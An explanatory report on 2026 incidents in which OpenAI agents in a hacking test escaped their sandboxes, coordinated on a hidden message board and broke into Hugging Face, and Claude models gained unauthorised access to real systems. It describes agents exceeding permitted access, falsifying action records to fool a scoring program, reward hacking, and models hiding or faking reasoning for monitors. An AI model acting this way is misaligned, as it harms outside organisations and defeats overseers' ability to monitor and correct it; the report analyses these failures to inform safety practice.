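Some failures may also take too long to appear for this method to work. An agent that trains a model for half an hour per attempt can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for three days, the agent could not finish even one test within the 48 hours.

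## The incidents and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Some failures appear only after models have worked for days, and in July 2026 one such failure at OpenAI affected another company. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found an unauthorised way to communicate and get onto the internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. These numbers come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

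Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was and had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI expected

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from the other agents. The company had tested the sandboxes and expected them to hold. But some agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service with an internet connection, which they used to get out of the sandboxes.

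An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, did some. Neither had the protections that OpenAI builds into the versions its customers use. The table draws on the company's technical report and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Safeguard | What it does | Why it was not running |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters | Block dangerous hacking requests | They would have hidden what the models could do |
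| Product instructions | Tell the model to stay within bounds | Research tests used shorter, generic instructions |
| Automatic review | Has a second model check risky actions first | OpenAI used it in products, not in these tests |
| Reasoning monitors | Read the chain of thought and flag bad behaviour | OpenAI had concentrated on coding agents and training runs |

Switching off the filters made sense because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, since a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the test score.

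OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little flattering, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It also found that its product software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents attacking, although seven might never have organised an attack on this scale.

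### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
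| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym | Advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents had disabled the shared service and taken control of it | Repaired and restricted it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Began stopping the test |
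| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI took 12 days to discover what they were doing with it. Once staff investigated the alert of 19 July, they identified the source in about a day.

Even allowing for hindsight, the warnings before the July attack were specific. Staff had already seen unauthorised communication and unauthorised internet access, the two things that made the attack possible. On 27 June, the people responding to the alert identified the agents' improvised message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response.

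### What surprised the investigators

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

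In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong. She expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not hundreds working together. She thought reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group and tried to falsify records of their actions.

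She also wrongly assumed that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Within hours of meeting, they had worked out how to produce the answers. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

The trouble seems to have started with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

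About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people, and the examples were small. But investigators read the same transcripts, and Cotra warns that they might have missed more extensive tampering.

Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. Nobody can measure the distance between cheating on a test and taking over a company, so the percentage only expresses how alarmed she was. Her stronger point is that these agents made little attempt to hide from people, and later ones might try harder.

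### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, the first was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the three cases.

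In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the internet access to a mistake in the setup of another company's test environment. As at OpenAI, the models ran without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. In one case, according to Casar's letter, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

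Mythos 5 mistook the real systems it attacked for a test, whereas testers usually worry about models that recognise tests. Teaching models to tell the two apart might have prevented this attack, but it might also have made other test results less trustworthy.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a fourth case on 4 August. Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it access.

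Both companies traced part of the problem to training. OpenAI found that it had rewarded models for going outside the rules on broken training tasks that they could not complete any other way. This rule-breaking became more common during a training run for the research model that led the attack. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. It also now tests models on a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that they cannot complete within the rules. But it warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and calls the subject "unsettled science".

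Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments for several weeks. When it resumed testing, it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

In a separate report published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a much simpler lapse. Between May 2025 and April 2026, it ran 133 million contractor chats without the filters that should stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

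### Misbehaving agents or a badly built sandbox?

These incidents can be read as evidence that nobody knows how to make capable agents keep to their limits. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Some refused to take part, but of the 533 active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Telling such agents the rules is not enough, since they could already state them.

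Security specialists have offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to contain a dangerous test. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, researchers who studied the attack said its techniques were old and that any skilled human team would use them. The attack was also noisy, and people could have stopped it. A writer for the security news site WeLiveSecurity argues that it is inappropriate to blame a rogue agent when people failed to control it. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a blog post on the incident, blames Hugging Face's security as well as OpenAI's.

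OpenAI's repairs support the second explanation. It cut dangerous tests off from the internet, including indirect access through other services, and put several independent barriers around them. These repairs didn't require a theory of how models generalise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't tell how clearly it told them to stay inside the sandbox.

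The British case is hard to explain as a failure of containment, because the testers meant Mythos 5 to have internet access and only its own judgement kept it within bounds. Browser agents and many other agents work under similar conditions. OpenAI's product safeguards would have caught many of the dangerous actions in July, which is reassuring, but they only reduce the chance of an attack.

The two explanations are compatible, since the models' behaviour explains why an attack began and poor containment explains why it reached another company. thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* similarly describes a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. Containment was quicker to fix, and better containment would have protected Hugging Face even if the agents had behaved just as badly.

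### Which gaps caused the incidents

| What went wrong | Who knew beforehand | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recognised that an attack was out of bounds and continued | Developers knew that models cheat, but nobody could reliably prevent it | Science |
| Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning | Nobody had a dependable test for this behaviour | Science |
| OpenAI's leaders did not understand that agents were communicating | Another team had seen it in May | Awareness |
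| Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet | Anyone who checked the setup could have found out | Awareness |
| OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests | OpenAI, which used them elsewhere | Practice |
| ExploitGym continued after the alert of 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Practice |

Some facts are harder to classify as gaps in awareness or in practice. Nobody knew about the particular software flaws that let OpenAI's agents out, but security engineers assume that any large program has flaws and add a second barrier in case the first fails. ExploitGym had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. Giving agents very large budgets to attempt them was a gap in practice if the people running the test knew of this warning, and a gap in awareness if they didn't.

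Experts also told Fortune (2026) that the models may have been dangerous enough for OpenAI's own rules to require pausing their development. If so, the company broke those rules.

Better practice would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The gaps in science matter more for the future, because monitoring and containment have to keep working as the models get better at defeating them.

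### The pauses and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and locked its weights away. In August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

By then, OpenAI had changed its procedures. It required a monitor to read the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they trained or were tested with tools. Serious alerts now went to someone on duty at any hour, who had to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also clarified who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, and began training models to stop and ask for help when a task was impossible.

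On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

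### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but said this did not mean halting training. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had said that alignment audits were getting hard, wrote the same day that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

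On 22 November Pachocki published "Perplexity and Intelligence". His earlier "An Alien Mind" had described how little developers can predict about their models. He proposed common limits for the industry and said that companies should go past them only as they come to understand how their models behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). He also released figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining. Other companies need figures like these to check a limit on progress, so publishing them is a concrete step towards such a limit.

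Two days later, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said the best internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote false reasoning for human monitors. Some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

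Readers can't tell how many of these people had seen the tests, and the claim about false reasoning would need published evidence. But much of the report fits what the companies had said publicly. Pachocki had written that monitoring a model's reasoning was becoming less dependable. Anthropic had disclosed "Model 2", a system more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

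OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July incident supports that, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack.

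Politicians responded within a day. Casar said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own, which he calls "the fundamental dilemma" in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this dilemma. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

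| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because each company would gain by breaking it. A fine of more than 1 for racing would solve it by making slowing down the better choice for each company.

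The situation changes if racing is also dangerous for the company that does it. Suppose the risk of causing a disaster lowers the reward for racing against a slower rival from 4 to 2, and leaves the other numbers alone. A now prefers to slow down if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. If q is the probability that B slows down, slowing down gives A an average of 3q, and racing gives it 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing down is better when:

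3q > 1 + q, so q > 1/2

In this version A needs only enough confidence that B will slow down, and outside evaluators could provide it. That confidence is harder to get with more rivals. If A has four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent. That is too low if even one company that keeps racing spoils the benefit.

The second version fits Anthropic's position better, since the company says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach". OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but its August pause lasted only two weeks, so OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by falling a year behind.

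### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is a fair counterexample to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But delaying a release protects only the people who would have used the model, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release.

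President Trump also rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the same day leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. In terms of the payoff table, the accord helps companies that already want to slow down trust one another, but it does not fine those that race.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the fears a distraction. He said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that companies would face enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Huang would lose money if the labs slowed down, because Nvidia sells the chips they train on. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent harm it can afford to pay for, such as a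 break-in at another firm. It gives much less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company, as steamboat passengers found when they tried to sue owners with no money.

The best argument against a slowdown comes from OpenAI's account of the incident. The company expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar hacking abilities soon, and says defenders will need capable AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. If only the most careful companies slow down, defenders may have weaker tools when those attacks come. This is a good reason to keep giving security teams capable models, but it doesn't justify training the next model before the company can contain the current one.

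### Are the companies catching up?

OpenAI and Anthropic became better at running dangerous tests in the months after July. They put stronger barriers around their models, watched the models more closely and gave staff clearer instructions for stopping a run. In July, Hugging Face had found the break-in before OpenAI did. In September, OpenAI stopped the training run in which an agent had broken through the barriers and disclosed the problem within about five days.

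It is much less clear that the companies understand their models better. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August after tightening its controls, and an agent evaded a restriction less than a month later. It is encouraging that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests found a serious fault before customers had the model. But OpenAI had spent the summer trying to teach its models to respect limits, and it still could not rely on this one to do so.

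The pauses are weak evidence of progress, because most of them followed a failure. A company that understood its models well would more often pause because it predicted one. The incidents also show that release day is too late to ask whether a developer understands its model. An agent can do harm as soon as it has tools and a possible route to the internet, which may be months before any customer uses it.

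METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Better investigations would help, and METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which goes well beyond reading a week of transcripts. The evaluators Amodei proposed could check whether a company follows its own rules, but they would still need a test that predicts when a model will break those rules.
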